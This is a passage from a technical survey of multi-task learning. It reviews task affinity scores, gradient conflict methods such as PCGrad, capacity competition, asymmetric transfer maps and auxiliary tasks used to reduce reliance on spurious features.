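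Fifty and colleagues state conditions under which the partner with the higher score does lower the loss more. Task a's loss must be strongly convex and smooth, with curvature between a positive minimum α and a maximum β. The learning rate can be at most 1/β, the three tasks' gradients must have equal length, and the lower-scoring task's gradient must point far enough away from task a's. They call these conditions fairly mild, and the last one is easy to meet if the curvature is almost the same in every direction. In their example, where the curvature varies tenfold, the guarantee applies only if the lower-scoring task's gradient points almost directly against task a's (a cosine of about -0.97 or less). Neural network losses are not convex, and the guarantee covers only a single step, so it offers little assurance about where a long training run will end.

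### Predicting affinity from the tasks themselves

Some properties of tasks can be measured before the tasks are trained together. In 2023, Ayman and colleagues computed more than 60 such properties for each pair of tasks, including the distance between the two tasks' examples, the spread of their labels, and how quickly a network learned each task alone. Their datasets covered exam scores in 139 schools, molecules that bind to 35 targets, 29 minefields, and 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. Each school, target, minefield or patient was a separate task. They also trained a network on every pair to measure how much training together actually helped, which required 9,591 networks for the schools.

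Distances between examples and the shapes of learning curves were among the most useful predictors, but the best ones varied by dataset. The lookahead score correlated with the gain on two of the four datasets but did not generally help predict it. The researchers then trained a predictor on a sample of groups and used it to discard unpromising groupings during a random search. For the schools, the total error was 86.5 with separate networks, 116.3 with one network for all schools, and 78.7 with the groups the search found.

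Other methods use gradients to avoid most of the training. *Efficient Task Grouping Through Sample-wise Optimisation Landscape Analysis* (Thakur, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an untrained network, takes one gradient step per task on a single example, and treats tasks as similar if their steps lead to nearby parameters. Fine-tuning usually moves a model's parameters only a short distance, over which the model's outputs change almost linearly. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) therefore uses gradients at the starting point to estimate the result of fine-tuning on any group of tasks. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) tests such estimates on language models with up to 34 billion parameters, and *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses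 them to group tasks in reinforcement learning.

A gradient score may rank partners correctly but be on a different scale from the gain, and averages over pairs miss effects that appear only in larger groups. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) addresses both problems by training a limited number of groups and using their actual gains to correct the gradient scores. The paper reports more accurate predictions than earlier methods, but the developer still has to do some of the joint training that the scores were meant to replace.

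### Checking the scores against real gains

In *"It's a Match!" A Benchmark of Task Affinity Scores for Joint Learning* (2023), Azorin, Gallo and colleagues compared six affinity scores on the same five Taskonomy tasks. They trained every pair of tasks together and checked how well each score predicted the gain for each target task with each partner, 20 gains in all. Across all pairs, the correlation between score and gain was between -0.15 and 0.08 for five of the six scores. It was -0.02 for the lookahead score, even though the researchers computed that score while training the same pair whose gain they wanted to predict.

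The sixth score, which Azorin and colleagues call label injection, reached 0.47. It measures how much a network for one task improves when given the correct answer to the other task as an extra input. It identified the best partner for four of the five tasks, but it requires about as much computation as training every pair together, which would show directly which pairs work best.

Some scores did well for particular targets. The lookahead score's correlation with the actual gains was 0.97 for estimating distance but -0.66 for finding edges. For edges, every score except label injection ranked keypoints as the best partner, presumably because the two tasks look alike. Training with keypoints made edge detection 9% worse, while training with surface normals improved it by 78%. With only four partners per target, a correlation can be high or low by chance, and one unusually helpful task has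 a large influence on the results. The benchmark therefore shows that these scores can fail badly on a standard set of tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how often they fail elsewhere.

### A test in language-model training

A company also has to group tasks when it adapts one language model to many lines of business but can maintain only a few versions of it. In *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (October 2026), Wu tested this case on Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about two billion parameters. Seven sources of training problems stood in for the lines of business: integral calculus, differential calculus, abstract algebra, linear algebra, statistics, algorithmic programming, and generic programming. They had to share four experts, each of which was an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged.

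Wu first measured transfer with two rounds of probes, each of which trained a fresh adapter on one source and recorded the change in accuracy on 80 problems from every source. After a correction for testing 49 effects at once, no effect was significant in the first round and one was in the second. The clearest pattern was that training on other mathematics helped with statistics. Across both rounds, 111 answers to statistics problems changed from wrong to right and 36 from right to wrong.

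A simple model then used the first round of probes to predict an expert's accuracy on each source. It added the probe effects of everything the expert would train on, in proportion to the amount, to the base accuracy. The grouping with the highest predicted accuracy put linear algebra with statistics and integral calculus with abstract algebra, kept the two kinds of programming together, and gave differential calculus an expert that also received a little data from three other sources.

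For comparison, Wu built two other groupings. One followed the subject labels, with one expert each for calculus, algebra, statistics and programming. The other was an uninformed default that spread every source evenly over the four experts. All three groupings used the same amount of data from each source and gave each expert the same amount of training. Wu trained each grouping once, starting from the same partly trained experts, and tested it on 400 new problems per source, sampling two answers to each problem.

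| Grouping | Mean accuracy | Difference from the subject labels, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject labels | 50.4% | |
| Probes | 47.9% | -2.43 (-3.84 to -1.14) |
| Uninformed default | 47.8% | -2.54 (-4.04 to -1.12) |

The probe-based grouping was indistinguishable from the default (a difference of 0.11 points, with an interval from -1.25 to 1.54), though Wu added this comparison only after seeing the results. Before training, the model had predicted that the probe-based grouping would beat the subject labels by 0.90 points. That prediction assumed that each source would go to the expert with the highest predicted accuracy on it, but in the test each source went to the expert that had received most of that source's data. When Wu recomputed the prediction under the test's rule after seeing the results, the predicted lead was 2.01 points. Such predictions tend to be too high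 because choosing the grouping with the highest predicted score favours groupings whose scores were overestimated by chance.

Differences between the probes and the test could explain the failure. A probe trains on one source, while an expert trains on several, which may interfere with one another in ways the additive model ignores. The probes also started from fresh adapters, while the experts had already had some training, so the transfer that the probes measured may have disappeared by then. But lost transfer can't be the whole explanation under the additive model, which predicts a tie with the subject labels, rather than a deficit, when there is no transfer between sources.

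The rule for assigning problems to experts also matters. Under the default, all four experts had received equal amounts of every source, so a tie-break sent every problem to the same expert. Changing the rule for the subject-label grouping alone shifted its predicted accuracy by 1.66 points, nearly as large as the measured gaps. The experts also saw less data from each source than the probes had, and most of the test problems for algorithmic programming came from a different benchmark.

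Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. The intervals in the table account for the choice of test problems and the randomness of sampled answers, but not for variation between runs, because each grouping was run only once. Under both the subject labels and the probes, problems from the two programming sources were answered by an expert trained only on programming, with nearly the same mix of data. Yet these two sources account for about 0.96 of the 2.43 points between the groupings, so a good part of the gap may have little to do with which sources shared an expert. Repeated runs would settle this, and Wu estimates that running both groupings once more would take about 38 hours on a single graphics processor. Until then, the test is a reason not to rely on single-source probes for grouping, but it is weak evidence that subject labels are better.

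### Affinity on familiar data

All these scores are based on loss or accuracy on data similar to the training data. Measuring them on held-out examples makes little difference. Fifty and colleagues found that lookahead scores on validation data had a correlation of 0.98 with those on training data. A developer who wants accuracy can therefore use the training-data scores, but neither version measures how an auxiliary task steers generalization.

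In the two-input network, for example, the lookahead score cannot distinguish the auxiliary task that leads to the intended behaviour from the one that leads to the proxy. Swapping x1 and x2 turns one task into the other but leaves the main data unchanged, since x1 and x2 are equal there. Both tasks therefore have the same affinity for the main task when averaged over random starting weights.

A developer could also use the formula with L_j as the loss on disambiguating examples labelled with the intended answers, such as photographs of wolves on lawns. A positive score would then mean that a step on the auxiliary task moved the network toward the intended behaviour. The developer would need to have such examples, and a task that helps early in training can still do harm by the end.

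## When one task harms another

In the benchmark of affinity scores, edge detection got 9% worse when trained together with keypoints, but the cause is not clear from that figure alone. Two tasks may push the shared parameters in opposite directions, or compete for the limited number of features a network can hold. Training on one task may overwrite components that the other needs. If the total amount of training data is fixed, a new task may also displace more useful examples. The remedy depends on the cause. A larger network reduces competition for capacity, for instance, but does not restore displaced examples.

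### Conflicting gradients

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls the gradients of two tasks conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their inner product negative. Suppose two tasks share two parameters and have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (-0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is -0.6, so a small gradient descent step on the first task alone raises the second task's loss.

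Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For the first task this gives

g₁ - (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.6 · (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The result is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it leaves the second task's loss almost unchanged. Projecting g₂ in the same way gives (0, 0.8), and the sum of the two projected gradients, (0.64, 1.28), is then used to update the network.

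In this example, PCGrad only makes the step 1.6 times longer. The plain sum of the gradients, (0.4, 0.8), has the same direction and already lowers both losses. PCGrad changes the direction when one gradient is much larger than the other. If g₁ is (10, 0), the plain sum is (9.4, 0.8), and a small step lowers the first task's loss but raises the second's. PCGrad's sum is (6.4, 5.6), which lowers both. Yu and colleagues say that conflict is not harmful on its own. They expect harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, which makes a step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than expected from the gradients. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

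Later studies found a weaker link between conflict and harm. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the number of conflicting gradient pairs throughout training did not correlate well with performance. According to *Recon* (2023), methods such as PCGrad only slightly reduce how often conflicts occur, and sometimes increase it. *ForkMerge* (2023) found that negative transfer could be more severe when the gradients agreed, and that it depended strongly on the weight λ on the auxiliary loss. The paper suggests that a conflicting auxiliary task can reduce overfitting even while it slows training on the main task. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) concluded that the effect of conflict on the training loss cannot by itself explain transfer.

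Researchers still use the idea of conflicting gradients. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) presents a method that removes the conflicts among all tasks at once, which earlier methods did not do. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) attributes interference between languages to conflicting gradients.

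Removing conflict between task gradients does not determine which rule a network learns. In the two-input network, the auxiliary task that favours the proxy is a mirror image of the one that favours the intended behaviour, so PCGrad treats them alike. Once the network fits both the main and auxiliary tasks exactly, both gradients are zero however much it relies on the proxy, leaving no conflict to remove. PCGrad can even work against steering. If relying on the proxy lowers the main training loss, as relying on surgeons' ink marks did for the skin-cancer classifier, an auxiliary task that pulls the network away from the proxy will conflict with the main task, and PCGrad will remove the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the main loss.

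### Competition for capacity

A network can also neglect some tasks because it is too small to learn them all. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. They defined a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task's answers. They proved that the best network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utility.

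Suppose 95% of the examples belong to a common task and 5% to a rare one, and the features of each task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units uses all of them for the common task, even though one unit could learn the rare task's main feature. A fifth unit would learn that feature. Longer training does not help in this case; in the 32-task experiments, training for ten times as long did not lower the loss.

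In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned something from each batch of rare examples but lost it before the next. Wide networks kept what they learned because they had already fitted the common tasks so well that those tasks' gradients were too weak to overwrite much. The researchers saw the same pattern when they pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their gradients for different tasks interfered less with each other.

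An auxiliary task with a small share of the training mixture may fail to steer a small network because the network never learns it. Adapters can make capacity scarce even in a large model. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) analyses LoRA, a common type of adapter, as a channel with limited capacity. Tasks that have much in common can share one adapter, while weakly related tasks need a larger adapter or separate ones.

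### Overwritten components

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether fine-tuning on one task damages another because both depend on the same parts of the model. The researchers used four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of task: classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translation. They measured the importance of each internal connection by estimating how much the output would change if the connection's signal came from a corrupted input. For each pair of tasks, they then compared the 400 connections most important to each task.

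Fine-tuning on one kind of task generally lowered performance on the others, and Li and colleagues report that the drop was larger where the overlap was larger. Their figures for the largest model, Llama-2-7B, do not fit this pattern. Fine-tuning that model on one question-answering dataset lowered its performance on a translation dataset by 88%, though the overlap was only 3.5%. Fine-tuning it on Yelp reviews changed its performance on the same question-answering dataset by less than 1%, though the overlap was 44.5%. Across all 24 pairs listed for this model, the correlation between overlap and the drop in performance is slightly negative.

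They also froze the shared components in two of the smaller models and fine-tuned only the remaining parameters. This improved performance on the second task in all nine combinations of model and tasks, by 2% to 84% over ordinary fine-tuning. The result supports the idea that overwriting shared components causes some of the harm. However, they compared this method only with ordinary fine-tuning, and freezing the same number of randomly chosen components might also have limited the damage.

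Similar tasks with comparable overlap mostly benefited. In Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning on Yelp reviews improved the classification of film reviews by 52%, with an overlap of 40%. Overlap therefore indicates, at most, how strongly two tasks affect each other, not whether the effect is good or bad.

Closely related data can also interfere when mixed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, took 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems and had a language model construct a reversed version of each. For example, if the original asked for a gas molecule's energy given its temperature, the reversed problem would ask for the temperature given the energy. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.6% on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on the originals, 46.6% after fine-tuning on the reversed problems, and 31.5% after fine-tuning on both. The mixture contained each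 set in full, so the drop cannot be due to leaving examples out. With 14 billion parameters, the mixture (53.6%) did better than the originals alone (50.6%) but worse than the reversed problems alone (57.4%).

### A map of which tasks help

Companies that adapt a language model to a specialized field often have another model turn documents into several kinds of exercise, then train on all of them. *A HELPS B WHILE B HURTS A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) tested this practice. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write eight types of exercise from 110 scientific papers on motor control: filling in blanks, multiple choice with one correct answer, multiple choice with several, matching terms, definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions (combining two pieces of evidence) and critiques of a study's methods. Because all eight types came from the same papers, they differed mainly in what they asked.

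The study consists of 751 fine-tuning runs. In the runs used to measure transfer, Siboni and Rostami chose some types as sources, divided a fixed budget of 6,000 examples equally among them, and tested the model on a type they had left out. Adding sources therefore reduces the number of examples from each one, from 2,000 with three sources to about 857 with seven.

For each target T, they fitted the regression

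accuracy on T = μ + Σ β_S · z_S

where z_S is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 if it is not. The coefficient β_S is the predicted change in accuracy when S joins the mixture at the same total budget. To build what they call the *transfer map*, the researchers subtract the average coefficient for that target, so each entry gives the change when S replaces an average source. If three sources have coefficients of 4, 1 and -2, the average is 1, and their entries are 3, 0 and -3. The second source has an entry of 0 although adding it raises accuracy by one point.

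The entries for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, include the following, in percentage points.

| Types A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, multi-hop questions | +5.27 | -1.24 |
| Critiques, multi-hop questions | -9.72 | -3.85 |
| Critiques, causal explanations | -2.37 | +3.11 |
| Causal explanations, multi-hop questions | +2.55 | +10.71 |

Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions harmed performance on definitions. The harm also holds in absolute terms, since adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.92 points. The effects in the two directions differed by more than chance would explain in 14 of the 28 task pairs, and in three pairs one task clearly helped the other but was clearly harmed by it.

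Before fine-tuning, the model answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Training on all seven other types raised this only to 22%. Siboni and Rostami then kept only the sources whose coefficients were positive before they subtracted the average. This removed critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, and accuracy rose to 34%. When critiques were the target, training on all the other types raised accuracy from 7% to 8%, while training on the selected mixture raised it to 16%.

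Part of this gain could come from having more examples from each remaining source (1,500 instead of 857), but another run in the study suggests that this is not the main reason. A mixture of all the sources except critiques, with 1,000 examples each, reached 32.1% on multi-hop questions. Adding critiques removed only about 143 examples from each other source, yet accuracy fell to 22.0%. Losing so few examples is unlikely to explain most of the ten-point drop, so the critiques themselves probably did the harm.

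Later training may overwrite what a model learned earlier. Siboni and Rostami trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a block of definitions and a block of critiques, testing both orders with the same examples. Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.55 points higher when the definitions came last. They had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would work better in every pair, but only this pair confirmed it among the five in their main test. Three gave no clear result, and in one the opposite order was better.

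Answer style complicates all these numbers because the study counts an open-ended answer as correct if an automatic measure scores it as similar enough to a reference answer, and format as well as content can affect that score. When Mistral-24B, a model from a different developer, was trained on every other type, 94% of its critiques were longer than one sentence, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. When only one-sentence answers were counted, the two largest gains from selection remained nearly intact, but two of the eight gains disappeared or reversed. A source can therefore lower a target's score partly by teaching the model to answer in a different form.

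### Adding more tasks, or more similar ones

Developers often include every available task because earlier studies found that accuracy on new tasks rises with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami proved that this trend cannot show that the number of tasks itself helps. The size of a mixture is the sum of its z_S values, so adding a constant to every coefficient and subtracting it from a separate per-task bonus leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, suppose three tasks have coefficients of 4, 1 and -2 with no bonus, or 3, 0 and -3 with a bonus of one point per task. Both versions predict a gain of two points for a mixture of the first and third tasks, and they also agree on every other mixture.

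If accuracy rises with the number of tasks, the average added task helps, but some tasks may still do harm. On Qwen3-32B, accuracy on causal explanations rose by 2.9 points per additional source, while accuracy on definitions fell by 0.8. After removing differences between targets, the choice of sources explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on held-out mixtures, and the number of sources explained 11%. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and less than 1%.

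Choosing the sources most similar to the target fails for another reason. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a pair whose effects differ by direction, like definitions and multi-hop questions. It also doesn't show whether a source helps or harms, since a harmful source can resemble the target as closely as a helpful one. Siboni and Rostami built a selector that ranked sources by how similar their text was to the target. With the same number of sources, its mixtures scored 3 to 10 points below the map's on multi-hop questions and critiques across the two models. When the selector could choose five sources for multi-hop questions, it included critiques, and the gap grew to 13 points on Qwen3-32B and 16 on Mistral-24B. These comparisons use one run per mixture.

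A selector that trained on each source alone and kept the best ones came within 2.7 points of the map on these papers. Single-source runs therefore helped to choose sources here, but they did not improve the groupings in Wu's experiment with shared experts.

### Predictions for new mixtures, models and subjects

Before running the tests, Siboni and Rostami recorded how much the map's mixture should outperform training on all seven sources. They tested three targets on each of the two models and, with Qwen3-32B, on a second corpus of 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. In one of the nine cases, the map's mixture included every source, so there was nothing to test. The table gives the other eight in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

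| Setting | Target | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Causal explanations | +2.6 | -0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Multi-hop questions | +9.9 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critiques | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Mistral-24B | Causal explanations | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Mistral-24B | Multi-hop questions | +14.9 | +13.8 |
| Mistral-24B | Critiques | +5.0 | +8.6 |
| Cancer abstracts | Causal explanations | +1.2 | -1.0 |
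| Cancer abstracts | Multi-hop questions | +2.7 | +3.1 |

The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change and 9.3 for predicting from the number of sources. The map predicted the wrong sign twice, but in both cases the measured loss was small enough to be due to chance.

The map changed little from model to model. Maps fitted to five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, correlated with the largest model's map at 0.76 to 0.92, and the map for Mistral-24B did so at 0.88. The mixtures chosen with the largest model beat training on everything in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller ones, by 4.4 points on average. A developer could therefore measure transfer on a small model and use the result for a large one. Even on the largest model, 24 runs gave nearly all the benefit of the full set and took about 22 hours on a single GPU.

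Training on critiques lowered scores on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every model size. This is hard to attribute to competition for capacity, which should affect larger models less. However, the adapters had the same rank (a measure of how much an adapter can change) in all the models, so the tasks may still have competed for capacity within the adapters.

The map carried over less well to the cancer abstracts, where it correlated with the original maps at only 0.28 to 0.55. Critiques were still the most harmful source for multi-hop questions. Mixtures chosen with the map modestly improved performance on multi-hop questions and made no clear difference on causal explanations. The second corpus also had shorter documents, much less training data and a tenth as many test items, so the change of subject may not explain the weaker results.

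Selecting sources for one target also lowered accuracy on the other task types, by an average of 2.4 points compared with training on everything. A developer who wants one model to do many things well therefore cannot simply use the best mixture for each.

The method needs only a test set for the target, not training examples. That set could consist of disambiguating examples, as with the lookahead score, and the map would then estimate each source's steering effect. Siboni and Rostami measured only accuracy on types of exercise, so their results do not show whether steering effects are as close to additive.

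### One-way transfer across languages and images

Transfer between languages is also asymmetric. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one combination of language and benchmark at a time, then tested them on all the others. The study covered 11 languages and four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.89 points on average, but it fell by a point or more in 7.1% of cases when only the language changed and in 11.4% when only the benchmark changed.

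Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, helped performance on the other benchmarks most, but performance on TruthfulQA was also the easiest to damage. Training on each of the other benchmarks improved performance on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but training on Global-MMLU barely helped the others. TruthfulQA may have appeared to help most partly because the models learned to produce full answers for it but only a short answer label for the other benchmarks.

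Hindi and Bengali gained least from training in other languages, although training in them helped other languages. When the benchmark stayed the same and the language changed, the target language accounted for 75% of the variation in transfer and the source language for 9%. Choosing a better source language may therefore make little difference for some targets.

Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with 13 visual tasks and three models that process both images and text, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They divided each change in accuracy by the gap between the original score and 100%, so a rise from 80% to 85% counts as 0.25 and a fall from 98% to 97% as -0.5. Training models to match corresponding points on similar objects consistently helped other tasks. Training them to match parts with the same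 function tended to harm other tasks, even though the two kinds of training sound alike.

In the largest model, nine tasks all helped one another, while another group of four all harmed one another. Positive transfer increased with model size, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend. Huang and colleagues found less interference in larger models when tasks were trained in the same mixture. In the experiments above, by contrast, each model trained on a single task and could lose abilities it already had, and extra capacity did not reliably prevent this.

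## Auxiliary tasks against misleading features and proxy goals

Researchers need disambiguating examples to measure a steering effect, and several groups have collected or built them for text, photographs and game-playing agents. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current ones, so their scores are only of historical interest. The reasons auxiliary tasks worked or failed are still useful, and two studies, from 2025 and 2026, build on them.

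### Sentence pairs that share their words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In MNLI, a standard training set with 393,000 pairs, word overlap is a proxy for implication, because the first sentence usually implies the second when they share most of their words. A test set called HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. Paraphrase detection has a similar problem in QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs, where two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. The test set PAWS includes pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning.

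Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether auxiliary datasets help with such pairs. They fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, first on the main task alone and then together with other datasets, with all of the model except the last layer shared between tasks. The auxiliary datasets were SNLI (a second inference dataset), QQP and PAWS when the main task was inference, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was paraphrase identification. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

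| Model and main task | Familiar data, alone | Familiar data, with auxiliary data | HANS or PAWS, alone | HANS or PAWS, with auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 84.5 | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| BERT, paraphrases | 90.8 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 87.4 | 86.4 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | 91.5 | 91.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

In three of the four cases, the auxiliary data improved accuracy on the challenge set by 6 to 10 points and changed accuracy on familiar data by less than 1 point. RoBERTa gained nothing on inference, perhaps because its much larger pretraining set had already made it good at learning from rare examples. On paraphrases, even the best accuracy was close to chance.

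A few pairs in the main training data completely broke the word-overlap rule, 727 in MNLI (about 0.2%) and 247 in QQP. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of these from QQP and retrained BERT with the auxiliary data, accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing the same number of random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the auxiliary data therefore depended on a few hundred examples in the main data. BERT had scored 36.1% without auxiliary data, but that model had trained on the counterexamples, so the remaining benefit may be somewhat larger than the two-point difference suggests.

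Disambiguating examples in the auxiliary data mattered less. Leaving out HANS, which is full of them, lowered accuracy on PAWS by only 0.6 points, while leaving out the ordinary MNLI data lowered it by 3.6. The gains on HANS also tracked the counterexamples in the main training data, which in that case was MNLI. Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% belonged to one of the three kinds of pair in HANS. BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on that kind, but only from 52.7% to 53.1% on another.

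Tu and colleagues conclude that auxiliary tasks help a model generalize from the few counterexamples it sees, but do not let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen. This is a weaker effect than in the two-input network, where an auxiliary task changed the rule without any counterexamples in the main data. Their conclusion also suggests that an easy first step for developers is to search the main data for counterexamples and add more of them.

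Longer training also helped. When BERT trained on one task alone, its accuracy on familiar data levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping at the plateau would have produced a model that relied more on the proxy.

### Reconstruction and a constraint

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, looked for an auxiliary task that needs no additional dataset. They measured success by *worst-group accuracy*, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, after test examples are grouped by label and by the misleading feature. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, closely resembles the wolf problem. It contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in most training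 pictures, and the mismatched pictures are the disambiguating examples.

Their auxiliary task was to reconstruct the input after part of it had been hidden or distorted, which is also how the models had been pretrained. They justify this choice with a simple linear example. Suppose the intended feature and the proxy both average +1 for one class and -1 for the other, but the intended feature varies more around those averages (a variance of 0.6, against 0.1 for the proxy). A classifier tends to prefer the proxy because it is less noisy. Now add random noise with variance 1 to both features and train a model to recover the originals. The best weight on each feature is

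weight = V / (V + 1)

where V is the feature's average squared value. V is 1.6 for the intended feature and 1.1 for the proxy, so the weights are 0.62 and 0.52. Reconstruction therefore favours the intended feature for the same reason that classification favours the proxy. The argument assumes that the proxy is the less variable of the two. It gives no such assurance for photographs, where the network also has to reconstruct the background.

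As in the two-input network, however, an auxiliary task cannot rule out the proxy if the network has enough capacity for both features. Kulkarni and colleagues showed this with 1,000 artificial data points. The proxy agreed with the label in 900 of them. They fixed the total size of the weights in the shared layer at either 0.1 or 10.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, small shared weights | Worst-group accuracy, large shared weights |
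|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 64.2% | 48.3% |
| Main task and reconstruction | 94.0% | 0.0% |

With small weights, the two features competed for limited capacity, and the intended one won because both tasks could use it. With large weights, adding the auxiliary task gave worse results than training on the main task alone. For real images and text, the researchers replaced the fixed limit with a penalty on the activity of the last shared layer.

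The experiments compared the method with ordinary training and three methods designed to raise worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Bitrate-constrained DRO also gives more weight to difficult examples, but limits how complicated the weighting can be. Group DRO directly minimizes the loss on the worst group, so it needs a group label for every training example. The other methods used group labels only to choose among trained models. Besides Waterbirds, the tests covered MNLI, with negation words as the proxy, and CivilComments, where a model has to recognize toxic comments and may rely on mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

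| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 67.6% | 85.4% |
| JTT | 67.8% | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 68.9% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| Reconstruction with the penalty | 68.2% | 69.7% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% | 93.9% |

The auxiliary task performed about as well as the specialized methods that used the same labels, but much worse than group DRO on two of the three datasets. On Waterbirds, it scored 2.1 points higher than ordinary training, but its standard deviation across runs was 2.7.

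Without group labels, reconstruction alone left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds unchanged at 80.1%. The penalty alone raised it to 82.0%, and the two together raised it to 83.3%. But on a small sample of CivilComments, reconstruction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 53.7%. The artificial example shows why a constraint can be necessary, but not when one will help in practice.

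The criterion for selecting a trained model made a larger difference than the auxiliary task. When the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, scores for ordinary training rose from 80.1% to 85.4% on Waterbirds and from 51.6% to 67.4% on the small CivilComments sample. A developer who can label the groups in a validation set should probably do that before trying an auxiliary task.

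The method also depended on pretraining. Networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds reached 1.7% worst-group accuracy with reconstruction and the penalty, compared with 4.5% with ordinary training. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the 4,795 training images are too few to learn reconstruction from scratch, and an auxiliary task the network cannot solve does not constrain the features it uses.

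### The same information as an input or a target

Developers often have extra information about each example, such as where a photograph was taken. They can give it to the network as an input or train the network to predict it. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that these two uses can have opposite effects on the network's performance on unfamiliar data.

Suppose a satellite image x determines a feature w, such as how green the land is. The label y depends on w and on a hidden factor u, such as local farming habits, that the image does not show. The extra information z depends on both as well:

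y = a·w + b·u + noise

z = c·w + d·u

A model that receives z as an input can subtract the part due to w and recover u, which improves its predictions in familiar regions. But it estimates the weight on z from limited data, so the weight will be slightly wrong. If the weight is off by 0.1 and z is typically about 1 in size, the mistake adds 0.01 to the squared error. In a new region where u varies much more and z is typically about 10, the same mistake adds 1.

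If the network has to predict z from the image instead, it can't use u, because the image contains no information about u. The best it can do is find w. When developers then train the network to predict y, it starts from a few relevant features instead of the whole image, and it doesn't need z once deployed. For linear models with plenty of unlabelled data, Xie and colleagues proved that the expected error of this approach is no higher than that of ignoring z, however the distributions of x and u shift. The proof assumes that the equations still hold in the new region and that u still averages zero.

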